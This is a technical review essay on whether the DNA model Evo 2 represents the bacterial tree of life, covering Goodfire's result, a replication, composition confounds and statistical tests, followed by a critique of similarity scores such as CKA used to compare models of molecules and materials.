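Goodfire computed one vector for each of more than 2,400 bacterial species:

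1. Sample 4,000-base regions at random from the genome until they cover about 5% of it.
2. Run each region through Evo 2 and record the activations at layer 24 of 32, where probes for taxonomic groups had worked best.
3. Drop the first 2,000 positions of each region, where the model has had little context, and average the activations over the rest.

For a genome of 4 million bases, 5% is 50 regions, so the species vector is an average over about 100,000 positions.

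The angle between two species' vectors mostly increased with phylogenetic distance, but not linearly. Goodfire therefore also measured distances along the cloud of points. It linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours, the smallest number that joined all the species into one network, and found the shortest route through these links between each pair of species. The geodesic distance is the sum of the angles along this route. For example, if the route from A to C passes through B, with angles of 0.2 and 0.3 radians, the geodesic distance is 0.5 radians, even if the direct angle between A and C is 0.4.

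Geodesic distance increased roughly linearly with phylogenetic distance, except at the largest distances. Nearly all of those involved the Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with no cell walls and very small genomes. Goodfire suggests that the neighbour network may not capture this order well. The distances are better evidence than the UMAP plots of the species, which also show branches and clusters, because UMAP can create such shapes itself.

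### A learned ten-dimensional subspace

Goodfire then looked for a flat version of this structure. It fitted a linear map from each species' vector to ten numbers, so that the cosine similarity between two species' ten numbers tracked their phylogenetic distance. A second loss term rewarded accurate reconstruction of the original vector, so that Goodfire could estimate how much of the variance the subspace held. The predicted distances correlated with the true ones at 0.98, and the subspace held about 70% of the variance. Accuracy improved little beyond about ten dimensions.

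A correlation of 0.98 on the training species is weak evidence on its own. At this layer, the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 produces 4,096 numbers per position, which is more than the number of species. In principle, a linear map can then send the species to any 2,400 points in ten dimensions, including points that match a tree with shuffled species names. Goodfire also tested the map on species held out without regard to clade, and the correlation was about as high as on the training species. This counts against overfitting as the explanation, because a map that had only fit chance patterns in the training data would have failed on new species.

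However, a species held out in this way usually has close relatives in the training set, and the map only has to place it near them. Biological models often benefit from such relatives. Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) describes versions of the protein model ProGen3 that differed in how strictly similar sequences were filtered out of the training data. The version with the least strict filtering had the lowest loss, and its advantage over the version with the strictest filtering was 0.076 on proteins with 30% similarity to the training data but 0.329 on those with 90%.

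In a stricter test, Goodfire held out whole clades (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants). It left out about 20 clades per run, each with around 1% of the species, and the correlation for held-out clades was about 0.9. Goodfire suggests that each clade may have its own direction, which the map can't learn to ignore if the clade isn't in the training set. Some of the 0.98 may also have come from interpolating between close relatives. Holding out a clade of 24 species still leaves its neighbouring clades in the training set, so holding out whole phyla would be a harder test.

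A few deep splits in the tree can also produce a high correlation over all pairs of species, even if the finer branches don't match. Suppose that the species fall into two equal groups, with distances that average 1 within a group and 2 between groups, and a standard deviation of 0.2 around each average. Distances computed from a single bit that records each species' group would have a correlation of √(0.25/0.29) ≈ 0.93 with these distances, although the bit contains no information about relationships inside either group. Separate correlations within each class or order would show whether Evo 2's geometry follows the finer branches too.

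### What random regions remove and what they leave

Biologists usually infer an evolutionary tree by lining up the same gene from different species and comparing the letters. If Goodfire had fed Evo 2 the same gene from every species, similar inputs would have produced similar activations, whatever the model had learned. Goodfire instead sampled random regions independently from each genome, which removes most of this confound. Even if two genomes contain the same genes, only about 5% of the sequence sampled from one has a counterpart in the sample from the other.

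Random regions do not remove the overall composition of the genome. Related bacteria tend to have a similar GC content (the share of letters that are G or C), prefer similar codons (the three-letter words that specify amino acids) and use short runs of letters at similar rates. Averaging over 100,000 positions measures such habits precisely. Suppose that the activation at each position depended only on the last k letters. The species vector would then be

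average activation = Σ (frequency of w) · f(w)

where the sum runs over all k-mers w, and f(w) is the activation vector that follows w. The species vector would be a linear function of the k-mer frequencies, and distances between species would reflect differences in those frequencies and nothing else.

For k = 1, only the frequencies of the four letters remain. *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) describes a network for inferring trees. Early in training, its average over more than 1,000 positions contained little beyond base composition, so it was nearly identical for every species. Across all bacteria, however, GC content ranges from roughly 25% to 75%, so even these frequencies carry a good deal of information about ancestry.

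To test the role of composition, Goodfire trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict a species' position in the learned subspace from genome-wide statistics on the 340 possible runs of one to four nucleotides. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true positions. The first principal component of the subspace also correlated with the use of certain codons. Goodfire concludes that Evo 2 may infer a species from the "style" of its DNA, much as a language model can detect an author's style.

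A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to about 81% of the variance. The rest could come from longer patterns, memorised sequences or noise, since the vectors cover only 5% of each genome. But the 0.9 may overstate how directly composition determines the positions, because XGBoost could have used composition to match a species to its close relatives and then returned their positions. Holding out whole clades from training would show how much the prediction depends on relatives.

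### The replication

In October 2025, two participants in ARENA, an AI safety training programme, spent four and a half days trying to reproduce the result on one graphics processor. Their write-up, *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), covers 2,458 species and uses the same layer, region length and number of neighbours as Goodfire. They found the same kind of relationship, but a much weaker one. Geodesic distances had a correlation of 0.379 with phylogenetic distances, compared with 0.78 for Goodfire. The correlation for the learned subspace was 0.504, compared with 0.98, and the rank correlation for plain cosine distance was 0.105, compared with 0.80.

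The replicators think the choice of species is the most likely reason. Their species came from three chunks of Evo 2's training data, which may contain too many species from well-studied lineages and too few from others. Sparse coverage would also damage the neighbour network, and an earlier run with fewer species looked somewhat cleaner. Goodfire also did not specify its species, its training settings or the details of the probes it used to choose the layer.

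In another explanation, they mistakenly took Goodfire's 0.98 to be for held-out clades, and so not comparable with their own correlation of 0.504 on training species. Goodfire reports 0.98 for training species and about 0.9 for held-out clades, so the comparison is fair.

Two details of the replication suggest further explanations. The replicators mention five samples per genome in their notes. If each sample was a single 4,000-base region, the five covered only 0.5% of a 4-million-base genome, and the sampling error in each species vector was about three times as large as with 50 regions. The training correlation was only 0.504, which also suggests a problem with the fitting. With 4,096 numbers per species and only 2,458 species, a linear map should fit its own training data much better than that, even if it would not generalise. The replicators report that training converged, but it may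 have settled on a poor solution.

The write-up also mentions that the data for Evo 2's midtraining, a later stage of training, include text labels about every 131,000 bases that give an organism's domain, phylum and lower ranks. Evo 2 may therefore have learned some taxonomy from these labels as well as from DNA. Repeating the analysis on a version of the model from before midtraining would show how much the labels contributed.

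### Would a random projection do as well?

In an online discussion of Goodfire's result, one critic argued that a representation can have tree-like distances without representing ancestry. The critic's example assumes that evolution consists only of single-letter substitutions. Each position of a genome is coded as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter that is present and a 0 for each of the others. The squared distance between two genomes is then twice the number of positions at which they differ, which closely tracks their distance on the tree as long as few positions mutate twice. Yet the code only records letters and does not model evolution. The critic acknowledged that it would probably fail on random regions, but thought that slightly more sophisticated codes would still work. K-mer frequencies are an obvious candidate.

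The critic also argued that finding a low-dimensional subspace adds little, because even a random subspace approximately preserves distances, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. A random projection takes a vector's inner product with each of k random vectors. With suitable scaling, each squared product equals the vector's squared length on average, so the mean of all k is an estimate of that squared length. If the random vectors are Gaussian, the estimate's typical relative error is √(2/k), however many dimensions the original vector had. The difference between two points is a vector, so the same applies to the squared distance between them.

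To preserve every distance at once, the projection has to avoid a large error on any pair. *Dimensionality Reduction of Affine Variational Inequalities Using Random Projections* (2014) gives a bound for one vector: the probability that its squared length changes by more than a fraction ε is at most

2 exp[−(ε²/2 − ε³/3) k/2]

This falls exponentially as k increases, so k has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of points, a result for which Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, gave a short proof. The usual formula, which Rojo and Nguyen (2010), in *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, reduce by 13% to 30%, is

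k ≥ 24 ln n / (3ε² − 2ε³)

For 2,400 species and ε = 0.5, the lemma's formula requires 374 dimensions. The probability that a random projection fails for a given pair is then at most about 1 in 2.9 million. Summed over all pairs, this bound is just under 1, so at least one projection must work for every pair. For an error of 10% (ε = 0.1), the formula requires 6,671 dimensions, more than Evo 2's vectors have. With ten dimensions and ε = 0.5, the bound exceeds 1 even for a single pair, so the lemma gives no guarantee.

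The critic's argument requires only that the overall correlation be preserved, which is a weaker requirement. With ten dimensions, the typical error in a squared distance is 45%. If the squared distances have a standard deviation of 30% of their mean, and the errors for different pairs are roughly independent, the correlation between original and projected distances is about 0.54. With 374 dimensions, it is 0.97. The correlation is higher when the data vary along only a few directions, because the errors then affect different pairs in similar ways. If the data vary along a single direction, every distance changes by the same factor and the correlation stays perfect.

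A random ten-dimensional subspace of Evo 2's activations might therefore retain much of the original correlation of about 0.8, but it would not normally raise the correlation to 0.98. Goodfire reached 0.98 by fitting the subspace to the tree. The critic's comparison would be fairer if it fit a ten-dimensional subspace to k-mer frequencies in the same way.

A defender of the result replied that its main point was the compact and detectable shape of the representation, which is some evidence that Evo 2 uses it. The critic agreed, but considered this evidence weak, because one would expect to find such a subspace even if the model didn't use it. For example, a probe on a video game's memory could probably detect that the player is tired, although the game never computes tiredness. A more informative test would be to move the activations towards another species' position in the subspace and check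 whether Evo 2's predictions shift towards that species' preferred codons.

### What 2.88 million pairs are worth

A set of 2,400 species contains 2,400 × 2,399 / 2 = 2,878,800 pairs, but these are not independent observations, because changing one species' vector changes its distances to all 2,399 others. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.0006 for a correlation near zero, and even a correlation of 0.002 would appear highly significant. The species are not independent either. Arcadia Science recounts an example from the biologist Joe Felsenstein in which two ancestors each give rise to 100 identical daughter species, so the 200 species amount to only two observations.

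The Mantel test (1967) accounts for the overlap between pairs that share a species. It tests the correlation between two distance matrices by permuting the species in one of them, so that rows and columns move together, instead of shuffling the individual distances.

The Mantel test does not account for relatedness between species. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of independent variables that each varied smoothly across a map. When the smoothness extended over long distances, the test gave false positives in 25% to 40% of cases, against a nominal rate of 5%. Increasing the number of sites from 50 to 200 raised the rate to as much as 55%. The test, like other unrestricted shuffles, destroys the smoothness of one variable and so underestimates how often the two matrices resemble each other by chance.

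The partial Mantel test is meant to correct for this by first regressing both matrices on a third, such as geographical distance. Guillot and Rousset found that the test still gave far too many false positives, because much of the smoothness remains after the regression. In a simulation that used the sampling sites and elevations from a study of a parasitic worm in Cameroon, its false positive rate was 27.5%.

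A shared evolutionary tree causes the same problem. In *Poor Statistical Performance of the Mantel Test in Phylogenetic Comparative Analyses*, Harmon and Glor (2010) simulated two traits that evolved independently on the same tree. The partial Mantel test found a relationship between them about 20% of the time. A version of the test that swaps close relatives more often than distant ones lowered the rate to about 5%, but it had less power than independent contrasts, a method that compares differences between branches of the tree.

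Harmon and Glor also found that the ordinary Mantel test had the correct error rate when testing whether a single trait follows the tree. If the trait doesn't follow the tree, related species are no more alike than others, so shuffling doesn't remove any similarity between them. Goodfire's distances can be used to answer this question for Evo 2, and with correlations as high as 0.98, chance is not a plausible explanation. Testing whether Evo 2's vectors contain anything about ancestry beyond composition is harder, because the vectors and the composition both follow the tree. An ordinary Mantel test between them would very probably give a tiny p-value even if neither influenced the other.

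A high correlation with the tree of life is not surprising in itself, because any large collection of inherited properties can produce tree-like distances. Suppose m independent properties of a genome drift at random along the branches. For each one, the expected squared difference between two species is proportional to the length of the branches that separate them. The average over all m properties has a relative error of √(2/m), the same formula as for random projections, so 200 properties would reproduce each tree distance to within about 10%. The properties of real genomes are not independent and are affected by natural selection, so they would reproduce the distances less accurately.

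### The controls so far

| Control | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random regions | Similar input sequences | Distances still followed the tree |
| Species held out without regard to clade | Memorising individual species | About as good as on training species |
| Held-out clades | Interpolating between close relatives | Correlation fell to about 0.9 |
| Predicting subspace positions from runs of up to four letters | Genome-wide composition | Correlation of about 0.9 |
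| Refitting the subspace with shuffled species | Flexibility of the fit | Not reported |
| Fitting the same subspace to k-mer frequencies | Composition without a network | Not reported |
| Random ten-dimensional subspaces | Distance preservation by any projection | Not reported |
| An untrained copy of Evo 2 | Architecture and averaging | Not reported |

The k-mer baseline is the most important missing control. If ten-dimensional subspaces of 4-mer and 6-mer frequencies also reached about 0.9 on held-out clades, Evo 2 would have added little beyond k-mer counts. If they reached only 0.6, the model would have extracted useful information that those counts don't capture. The shuffled refit matters less because the results on held-out species already make pure overfitting unlikely, but it would show how much of the training correlation the fit can produce from shuffled data.

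Other researchers do use k-mer baselines. *Protein Set Transformer*, a study of viral genomes, compared a model's embeddings with 4-mer frequencies. Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, tested five DNA models on 57 classification tasks, such as recognising promoters and splice sites. On 52 of them, a classifier that used only 6-mer frequencies outperformed one that used embeddings from the 1-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Adding those embeddings to the 6-mer frequencies made the average result worse, but adding embeddings from another model, NTv3, improved results on 46 of the 57 tasks.

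These tasks concern short functional sequences rather than ancestry, and Civale and colleagues used the final layer of a smaller Evo 2 model, so we can't infer from their results how well k-mers would do on Goodfire's species. But the results show that a foundation model's embeddings can be less useful than simple counts, so the comparison is worth making.

One participant in the online discussion proposed a different test, which is to build a tree from the embeddings and compare its branching order with the accepted tree. Similar tests of protein language models have given mixed results. *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?* (Tule, Foley and Bodén, 2025) reports that the models generally agree with conventional methods across 114 protein families. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that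 existing models consistently fail to recover phylogenetic structure when researchers compare embeddings by distance. On that paper's benchmark, the models did no better than counting the positions at which two sequences differ. The findings may be partly compatible, since embeddings can broadly agree with a conventional tree and still add nothing to a simple count of differences.

### Shuffled DNA and the two strands

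In *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, Raju (2026) used shuffled sequences to study what Evo 2's embeddings respond to. The experiment relies on DNA having two strands. A pairs with T and C with G, and cells read the strands in opposite directions, so each strand is the reverse complement of the other. For example, the reverse complement of AACG is CGTT. Raju argues that a model that has learned this symmetry should represent both strands equivalently.

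To test this, Raju computed the cosine distances between the embeddings of many sequences, did the same for their reverse complements, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. For pieces of human chromosome 22, the score was 0.879, which suggests that Evo 2 treats the strands alike. For synthetic DNA it was only 0.139. Raju then compared four sets of 10,000 sequences, each 1,000 bases long:

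| Sequences | What they keep from real DNA | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real pieces of chromosome 22 | Everything | 0.873 |
| Shuffled pieces | Each piece's own counts of adjacent pairs | 0.858 |
| Output of one Markov chain | The average frequencies of adjacent pairs | 0.167 |
| Random letters | Nothing | 0.139 |

The shuffle rearranges a sequence without changing how often each pair of adjacent letters, or dinucleotide, occurs. For example, AACAG and ACAAG both contain AA, AC, CA and AG once each. The Markov chain chooses each letter with probabilities that depend on the previous letter, and it uses the same probabilities for every sequence. According to Raju, the shuffled pieces recovered 97% of the gap between random and real DNA, and the Markov sequences recovered 3%. (The rounded scores in the table give 98% and 4%.) Each sequence's own composition is therefore enough to produce nearly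 all of the apparent symmetry.

Raju's conclusion that Evo 2's embeddings work as k-mer histograms goes beyond the evidence. Taking the reverse complement of a sequence replaces each k-mer with its own reverse complement, which reorders the histogram's bars but leaves the distances between histograms unchanged. A plain k-mer histogram would therefore score 1 in all four conditions, including on random letters, where Evo 2 scored 0.139. The embeddings must contain something else, such as information about order, or different weights for a k-mer and its reverse complement.

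A better explanation is that the embeddings mix composition with features that differ between strands. Some pieces of chromosome 22 are rich in A and T and others in G and C. These large differences are the same on both strands and probably dominate the distances between real sequences. In random sequences of 1,000 letters, GC content has a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points, so the strand-specific features have more influence and the score falls. The Markov sequences also have nearly identical compositions because they all come from the same chain, and Raju attributes their low score to this.

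GC content alone might even be enough to keep the score near 0.86. One could test this by generating random letters with the GC content of each real piece and recomputing the score. Comparing the embedding of each real piece with that of its shuffled version would test more directly whether order matters.

Civale and colleagues provide some evidence against the histogram interpretation. They used linear regression to predict embeddings from 6-mer frequencies. Averaged over the embedding's dimensions, the predictions explained only 17% of the variance in a typical dataset for Evo 2, compared with 75% for HyenaDNA, another DNA model. This result does not directly contradict Raju's, which came from a larger Evo 2 model and an earlier layer. The average also gives every dimension equal weight, but a few high-variance dimensions that vary with composition could determine most of the distances.

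Civale and colleagues also used a stricter shuffle that preserves the exact count of every 6-mer. It reduced the accuracy of classifiers on NTv3's embeddings, even after retraining, so those embeddings contain useful information about order. They did not report this test for Evo 2. It would be very useful to apply the same shuffle to Goodfire's bacterial regions. If the species distances stayed the same, 6-mer counts would be enough to explain the tree-like geometry. Raju's experiment cannot settle whether they are enough, because it used short pieces of one human chromosome rather than averages over bacterial genomes.

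Raju also estimated the mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, between embeddings and two kinds of sequence property, GC content and dinucleotide frequencies. For Evo 2, embeddings of 8,192 bases gave only 14% more mutual information than embeddings of 128-base windows. Raju takes this as a sign that the model captures local composition and little else. But both kinds of property measure local composition, so the test could hardly have detected anything else.

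Raju also applied this method to the protein model ProtMamba. Because such estimates are too high in small samples, Raju set a noise floor of 2.66 nats, the estimate for random vectors whose true mutual information is zero. The estimate for ProtMamba was 1.2 to 1.3 nats below this floor, and probes on its embeddings did no better than chance at distinguishing *E. coli* proteins from human ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the embeddings can't contain less information than the random vectors, and the estimator's bias must differ between the two. The probe results are better evidence that the embeddings lack this information, although an error in extracting the embeddings could have the same effect.

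### Composition as confound and as biology

Whether composition is a confound depends on the claim. If the claim is that Evo 2's activations carry information about how bacteria are related, composition is simply how they carry it. Goodfire points out that codon preferences reflect selection for fast growth in some species, and that GC content may reflect biases in how cells repair their DNA. Species inherit these traits. Recognising them also helps a model predict the next letter, so training favours learning them.

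Genome composition could explain the results without Evo 2 having learned the tree of life. A model could record each genome's composition without representing which species share an ancestor, and the distances between species in its embeddings would still follow the tree. Goodfire's results fit this explanation well, though they don't rule out a richer representation.

Residualisation removes the part of each species vector that k-mer frequencies predict, so that researchers can test whether the rest still follows the tree in held-out clades. A positive result would show that Evo 2 represents something about ancestry beyond those frequencies, or at least beyond a linear function of them. A negative result would be harder to interpret because composition evolved along the same tree, so removing it also removes information about ancestry that the model might have learned in another way.

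Species whose DNA composition doesn't match their ancestry would provide a clearer test. Some distantly related bacteria have independently evolved similar GC content, while some close relatives differ in it. If Evo 2 placed the distant species together and the close relatives apart, its geometry would reflect composition rather than ancestry. The Mycoplasmatales, the group for which Goodfire's geodesic distances depart from the tree, may be an example. They have unusually small genomes and read one of the usual stop codons differently. Comparing their positions with those predicted from k-mer frequencies would show whether composition explains the exception.

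## Similarity scores: do models of matter converge?

Goodfire could check Evo 2's geometry against a tree that biologists already had. Most of what scientific models represent has no such reference, so researchers often compare the models with one another. Many of these comparisons are motivated by the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, even if the networks differ in design and in the kind of data they receive, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. The original evidence came from language and vision models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its representations of captions resembled a vision model's representations of the matching images.

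The hypothesis that models converge seems especially plausible for matter, since the same quantum mechanics governs every molecule and crystal. But two models might also get a high similarity score because both encode the size of each molecule, or because any two sets of vectors as large as theirs would score high.

### Fifty-nine models, five datasets

Edamadaka and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 59 models. Many are interatomic potentials, which use the coordinates of a group of atoms to predict the group's energy and the force on each atom. Others take as input protein sequences, protein structures or SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). Three are general-purpose language models. The 59 models are far from independent, since eleven are configurations of one architecture, EquiformerV2, and eight are versions of another, Orb V3.

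The team ran the models on structures from five datasets: QM9 (organic molecules with up to nine atoms besides hydrogen), OMol25 (larger and more varied molecules), OMat24 and sAlex (inorganic materials), and the RCSB Protein Data Bank. They took each model's last hidden layer, averaged over atoms where the model gives one vector per atom, and used four measures:

- Centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of structures that are close neighbours in both models. The team used 25 neighbours.
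- Distance correlation compares all the distances between structures in one model with those in the other.
- Information imbalance takes each structure's nearest neighbour in one model and finds its rank among the structure's neighbours in the other. It is close to 0 if the neighbour is also the nearest there, and about 1 if its rank is random.
- Intrinsic dimension describes each model separately, so similar values are only indirect evidence of similar representations.

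On QM9, models that read the same kind of input were strongly aligned. Models that read SMILES aligned less strongly with models that read coordinates, but still above the highest values that earlier work had found between language and vision models. Edamadaka and colleagues point out that the molecules in QM9 are close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the pattern of bonds recorded in SMILES carries most of the information in the coordinates. Protein sequence models aligned with protein structure models nearly twice as strongly as the best pairs of SMILES and coordinate models did for small molecules. The team found intrinsic dimensions of about 5 for QM9, 8 for sAlex, and 10 for both OMat24 and OMol25.

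The main evidence for convergence is that, on OMat24, models that predicted energies more accurately had representations more similar to that of UMA Medium, the most accurate model. The models were trained on energies computed with different quantum-mechanical approximations, so the team subtracted the part of each energy that a linear function of the element counts could predict and compared the remainders. They did not remove composition from the representations in the same way.

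Most of the models that read coordinates had trained on materials, so OMol25 tested them on unfamiliar structures. Local alignment was lower on OMol25 than on OMat24, but global agreement was higher, with a higher distance correlation and an information imbalance closer to zero in both directions. Models clustered by architecture on OMol25 and by training data on OMat24. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that nearly all the models collapse onto a low-information representation that leaves out features needed to describe large molecules.

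Agreement alone can't show that information is missing, and the intrinsic dimension, which is 10 on both OMol25 and OMat24, does not suggest a collapse. The evidence for missing information is that energy errors were larger on these molecules, but part of that error could arise because OMol25's reference energies come from a different approximation than OMat24's. Still, if the models do represent these molecules poorly, a high global score is not a sign that they have converged on the physics.

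### The score that unrelated data receive

CKA starts from a table of similarities. Let K be the n-by-n table whose entry K(i, j) is the inner product of one model's vectors for inputs i and j, after subtracting the mean vector, and let L be the same table for the other model. Then

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √[Σ K(i, j)² · Σ L(i, j)²]

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. CKA is therefore the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors. It stays the same if either representation is rotated or multiplied by a constant.

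Now shuffle the inputs of the second model, which destroys any relation between the two. One might expect CKA to average zero. But the diagonal entries K(i, i) are squared lengths, which are never negative, and a shuffle always pairs them with other squared lengths. Write S for the sum of K's diagonal and T for the sum of L's. On average, the n products on the diagonal contribute

n · (S/n) · (T/n) = ST/n

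Because the vectors are centred, every row of K and L sums to zero. The off-diagonal entries of K therefore add up to −S, and those of L to −T. Their n(n − 1) products add another ST/[n(n − 1)] on average, bringing the total to ST/(n − 1).

S is also the sum of K's eigenvalues, and Σ K(i, j)² is the sum of their squares. Their quotient S²/Σ K(i, j)² is therefore the participation ratio, as measured on these n inputs, and the same holds for L. Dividing the total by CKA's denominator gives

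average CKA after shuffling = √(PR₁ · PR₂) / (n − 1)

For representations with d directions of equal variance, the participation ratio measured on n inputs is about nd/(n + d), so the chance level is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 directions, two unrelated representations score 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and 0.02 on 50,000. When the true participation ratios are much smaller than n, the measured values are close to them, and the chance level is about their geometric mean divided by n. For example, ratios of 4 and 16 with 1,000 inputs give a chance level of 0.008.

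In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call this inflation the width confounder and prove that it grows as d/n when all directions have equal variance. In tests on 1,024 images with pairs of real vision models from the same family, the score needed to beat chance rose with the pair's combined width (correlation 0.88). But the formula above depends on width only through the participation ratio, so the chance level is low even for a very wide model if its activations vary along only a few directions.

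The diagonal contributes a fraction (n − 1)/n of the chance level, which is nearly all of it. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal and adjusts for the centring, so unrelated data score about zero on average. Chun and colleagues' correction to the participation ratio works in much the same way.

The chance level of mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, k/(n − 1), does not depend on the width and is usually much lower. With k = 25 neighbours and n = 50,000 inputs, it is 0.0005.

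### One shared variable

Shuffling and debiasing correct for the score that unrelated data receive, but not for a trivial relation. When representations have few effective dimensions, one trivial relation is enough for a very high score.

In the extreme case, each model represents only the size of a molecule. Let sᵢ be the size of molecule i minus the average size. One model's vector is sᵢ times a fixed vector u, and the other's is sᵢ times a fixed vector v. If u and v have length 1, both models' tables of inner products have entries sᵢsⱼ, so CKA is exactly 1. Each table has rank one, since the n values sᵢ determine all n² entries as products sᵢsⱼ.

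The score stays high when the models represent much else besides. Suppose that size accounts for a share p of the variance in each model, and that the rest is spread evenly over m directions that have nothing to do with the other model. With many inputs,

CKA ≈ p² / [p² + (1 − p)²/m]

With p = 0.2 and m = 100, the score is 0.04/0.0464 = 0.86, which suggests that the models nearly coincide, even though four-fifths of the variance in each is unrelated to the other. The score is this high because CKA depends on squared variances, so one large direction outweighs a hundred small ones. Even if size accounts for only a tenth of the variance, the score is 0.55.

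This result would pass a shuffle test. Each representation has a participation ratio of about 22, so the chance level with 50,000 molecules is 0.0004, and shuffled scores would be far below 0.86. Debiased CKA would also be about 0.86, because that is the true similarity of the two representations. A better control is to shuffle only among molecules of the same size, as in the earlier example of enzymes and protein length. The shuffled scores would then also be about 0.86.

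Neighbour overlap is more robust in this example. It would be only a few times its chance level, because the unrelated directions determine which of the many molecules of similar size are closest. But shared variables can still inflate it. Suppose 50,000 molecules fall into 100 well-separated groups of 500, according to their chemical formula, and the two models arrange the molecules within each group in unrelated ways. Each molecule's 25 nearest neighbours are then random members of its group, so the expected overlap is 25/499, or about 0.05. That is a hundred times the chance level, although the models agree only on the formula.

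### Calibrating the score

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity score with a known maximum. Keep one model's representations fixed, shuffle the inputs of the other at least 200 times, and compute the score each time. The threshold τ is the value that at most 5% of the scores exceed, counting the real one among them. If s is the real score and the maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

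max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1.

The rescaling matters because width also inflates the scores of related representations. Suppose two models each have d directions of equal variance and their true CKA is c. On n inputs, the measured score is about (nc + d)/(n + d). If c = 0.25 and n and d are both 1,000, the measured score is 0.625. The threshold is just above 0.5, so the calibrated score is about (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.25, which is the true value. The uncorrected score approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true similarity.

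Depth causes a separate problem. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The expected maximum grows with the number of comparisons M, even for unrelated models. Gröger and colleagues show that it is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ measures its spread and C is a constant. To see the size of the effect, suppose that the scores are independent and normally distributed. Two models with 2 layers each have 4 layer pairs, and the expected maximum is about one standard deviation above the mean. Two models with 128 layers each have 16,384 pairs, and it is about four standard deviations above. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the inflation in real models is smaller, but deeper models still have an advantage.

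The remedy is to repeat the whole search over layer pairs in each shuffle. Each shuffle reorders the samples in the same random way for every layer of the second model, and the search then records the highest score over all layer pairs. The highest score from the unshuffled data is compared with these shuffled maxima. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum does not work, because picking the highest calibrated score inflates the result in the same way.

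### From Plato to Aristotle

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of language and vision models on 1,024 image-text pairs, using 204 pairs of models with widths from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. They measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability. The table also includes the Procrustes score, which they computed for only a subset of the pairs. This score is the distance that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible.

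| Measure | Compares | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Global geometry | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | Global geometry | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | Global geometry | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | Neighbourhoods | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | Neighbourhoods | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | Neighbourhoods | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The correction removes most of the evidence that global similarity increases with scale, but leaves the local trend unaffected. It does not show that the representations are unrelated, since all 204 pairs of models were still more similar than chance on both global and local measures. The correlation between global similarity and scale is still 0.45 under linear CKA, but there is none under debiased CKA. These correlations are based on only 12 language models, so 0.45 is not strong evidence of a remaining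 trend.

In another test, a version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, which suggests that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim, because two representations with the same global geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse is not true. Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues test both hypotheses on astronomical data in *The Platonic Universe*.

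### How much of this applies to matter

Width and depth can explain little of Edamadaka and colleagues' main result. They used only the last layer of each model, so no search over layers could inflate the scores. They mostly used 50,000 structures, far more than the 1,024 inputs in the work on language and vision. With 50,000 structures, two unrelated representations with 256 directions of equal variance each would have a CKA of only 0.005. Their main measure, CKNNA, uses only shared neighbours, and its chance level is at most about 0.0005. The ranking of model pairs stayed much the same when they varied the number of neighbours from 2 to 2,500. The trend on OMat24 is therefore the kind of local convergence that remained after calibration in language and vision.

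The corresponding trend on QM9 is weaker evidence. The team made that plot with 1,000 molecules and used distance correlation, reasoning that neighbourhoods may not be meaningful for unfamiliar structures. Their version of distance correlation is CKA with centred distances in place of inner products, so it too has a positive chance level. That level is about 50 times as high with 1,000 molecules as with 50,000. It is probably still modest, because the representations seem to vary along few directions. But the team included only a random baseline and described no shuffle test, and their results on OMol25 show that global agreement can be high where predictions are poor.

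Shared training data is a more serious concern about the OMat24 trend. UMA was trained partly on OMat24, and so were many of the other accurate models. Training on OMat24 should make a model better at predicting energies in that dataset. It should also make the model's representation more like UMA's, since Edamadaka and colleagues found that models with the same training data were consistently more similar than models with the same architecture. The trend could therefore appear even if accuracy had no effect on similarity. The best evidence against this explanation is that the trend also holds within families. The small, medium and large versions of EquiformerV2 trained on OMat24 share both architecture and data, and the larger ones are more accurate and closer to UMA. However, each family has only three sizes, and larger models in one family may approach UMA for reasons specific to that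 design.

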